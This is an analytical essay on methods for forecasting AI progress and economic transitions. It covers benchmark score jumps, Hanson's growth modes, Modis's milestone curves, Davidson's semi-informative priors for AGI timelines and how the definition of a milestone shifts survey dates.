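Test scores can change even faster than horizons. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI system scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and another scored 30% in July. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup, and 99.9% on a setup with memory features that OpenAI had designed.

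Someone extrapolating in July would have had two useful data points. A straight line through them gives about 40% for early September, which is too low, while constant percentage growth gives about 120%, which is impossible. A score near zero shows that a test is too hard for current systems, but not how much they must improve to pass it.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, followed a similar path. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected or removed faulty problems in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but those changes could explain only a small part of the rise.

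Over the same period, the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus for a broader milestone, "weakly general AI", moved later, and stood at August 2028 in July 2026. This can happen even while test scores rise quickly. If a milestone requires one AI system to pass several different tests, its date depends on the hardest test for that system, however quickly it passes the rest. A forecaster who expected the milestone in 2026 also had to choose a later date as the year passed without it.

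### Learning from two transitions

Some people forecast the next great change in technology from the whole of human history, which covers many years but includes very few turning points. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve with ever-faster growth to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

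The date also depends on which centuries go into the fit. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* applies a similar calculation to world output. Extrapolating from growth between about 1 and 500 CE gives infinite output sometime between 1700 and 2000. Using growth from 500 to 1000 instead gives a date of about 2100, and using 1300 to 1950 gives one in the late twentieth century.

The economist Robin Hanson thought history looked more like a series of steady growth rates with jumps between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted three such "modes" to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. He added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

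| Mode | Time to double | Date it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

If the next growth mode speeds growth up by as much as an earlier one did, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

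The precision comes from treating the three speed-ups as the only possible values. If we instead apply the prediction interval used for the ice dates to the logarithms of all three speed-ups, the 95% range for the next doubling time runs from half a week to about seven weeks. But the first speed-up compares economic growth with the growth of brains, which Hanson admitted is not obviously growth in output. Without it, only two speed-ups remain, and t rises to 12.7. The range then runs from about an hour and a half to seven years, which includes the possibility that growth does not speed up.

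The choice of formula also affects the forecast. Hanson first added the modes together, which required a fourth mode between farming and industry, and this version missed the data by 1.8% on average. His preferred version let the modes mix more gradually and missed by 1.7%. Although the two fit almost equally well, the first gave a next doubling time of anywhere between about 18 days and four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message sent to a mailing list in June 1998, had forecast a doubling time of between one month and four years. By December 2000, Hanson had shortened this to days, though he described the evidence as weak.

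Hanson dated the next transition by assuming that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of output as an earlier one. His preferred version of the model gave 1976, 1996 or 2072, and the first two dates had already passed. He also tested this version and a simple sum by fitting both only to data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, while the preferred version, which fitted the full record better, predicted only 22-fold. It had put the rise of industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that such models forecast growth rates better than the dates of transitions.

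World output growth between 2000 and 2019 provides a further test of the preferred version. With the values in the table, output should have grown about 2.7-fold as growth gradually approached industry's full rate, but it roughly doubled.

The main forecast will be much harder to test. In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson restated it as a change "within a century or so" to an economy that doubles every month or faster. A reader objected that this was hardly a prediction, since most people would be dead before anyone could check it. Hanson's post also tested the model on the past. The model implies that people moved gradually from foraging to farming, with no comparable revolution 50,000 years ago, and he cited archaeological finds that supported this. Such finds help show how past transitions happened, but they add no new transition from which to estimate the date of the next.

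### One early milestone moves the next by decades

The physicist Theodore Modis forecasts major turning points from the gaps between earlier ones. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024, first published in a journal in 2022) uses 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. Modis assumes that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and that all 28 are equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is therefore a constant divided by the gap that follows it. So although Modis describes the curve in terms of complexity and entropy, he is really fitting a series of gaps.

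He fitted the series with an exponential, in which the gaps shrink forever, and with an S-curve for total complexity, in which they shrink and then grow again. Both fitted about equally well, except that the exponential overshot the latest point.

| Milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

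Modis saw no milestone of this rank in the years after 1995, which was strong evidence against the exponential model. Modis (2012) had pointed out that the model implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, and nothing close to that number occurred.

The S-curve also missed, though by less. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, ten years earlier than the S-curve had predicted and 14 years later than the exponential had. He refitted the S-curve to 14 milestones from human history, including AI, and now expects the next one between 2050 and 2052. His earlier S-curve had put that milestone in 2078, so adding AI and changing the list of milestones made the forecast more than 25 years earlier.

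The new curve has three adjustable numbers, and Modis acknowledges that the fit depends heavily on the last six milestones, which have only five gaps between them. His dates for the main events make these gaps 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The repeated 46 is the main evidence that the gaps have almost stopped shrinking. If he had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the last gap would have been 17 years and the case for a bend would have been much weaker.

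Choosing the milestones involves even more judgement than dating them. Modis combined lists by scientists with 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he edited. He acknowledges that people remember recent events better than ancient ones, so milestones would seem to crowd together towards the present even if change had never accelerated. He replies that the most important events are remembered, and that the fit relies mostly on the period since the Renaissance. That helps with forgotten milestones, but not with recent ones whose importance people may overrate. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, repeats the forecast of about 2050 but calls the approach a heuristic indicator, which is fairer than presenting its forecast as accurate to within two years.

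### A base rate for something that has never happened

Hanson and Modis could count earlier transitions, but nobody has ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), so its observed frequency is zero. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asks how likely someone should think AGI is to be developed if they know only how long and how hard people have tried.

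His starting point is Laplace's rule. Researchers founded the field of AI in 1956, and the 64 years to 2020 count as 64 failures. The chance of at least one success in the next 16 years is then

1 − 65/81 ≈ 20%.

But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the field's first year and a 91% chance of arriving within its first ten. Davidson considers the 50% figure implausibly high, and it inflates every later estimate.

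He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/X. In his preferred version, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is

1/(X + n).

Laplace's rule sets X to 2. Davidson chooses X by looking at past classes of technology, such as ambitious but feasible inventions that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and settles on a range from 100 to 1,000. With X = 300, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

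Davidson also tried defining trials by growth in the total work done by researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems, instead of by year. Both were growing fast, so the same 16 years would contain many more trials.

| What counts as a trial | X = 1,000 | X = 300 | X = 100 | X = 100, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
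| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The values of X apply to calendar years, and the other rows use low, central and high settings meant to match them. Davidson combined the versions, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

Years without AGI hardly change the forecast. If someone judges that no AI system met Davidson's definition by the end of 2026, then with X = 300 the chance of AGI in the next year falls from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. So a very low forecast has to come from a belief that AGI was always likely to take centuries, not from the failure to build it so far. The calendar version also leaves out what AI systems have learned to do since 2020. Davidson intended his figure as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence, so quoting it today as a complete forecast would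 misuse it.

A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, called the idea useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" with a sensible probability. Davidson accepts that research is not a series of coin tosses, but replies that the formula can also describe a spread of beliefs about how much total effort AGI will require. This answers the complaint about trials, but the forecast still depends mainly on X, and X depends on which inventions the forecaster considers similar. Davidson says that different people using his method would get different results.

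### How the definition moves the date

In a 2023 survey, experts forecast two closely related milestones, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that AI systems drafted and RAND's researchers checked. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. RAND attributes part of this 69-year gap to the fact that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. Different wordings of the same definition also moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. The first date was 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted the year before, and the second was 48 years earlier.

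Sarma and colleagues add that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities are calibrated. Forecasts of narrower milestones could supply more. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI tests often reach their ceiling within two years of release; FrontierMath Tier 4 took 14 months. A forecaster who defines a milestone as a score on a named test therefore has a base rate to start from. Full automation of labour has no earlier cases to provide a base rate, and a forecaster who uses test scores as a substitute has to estimate how long it takes to get from a perfect score to an automated job.
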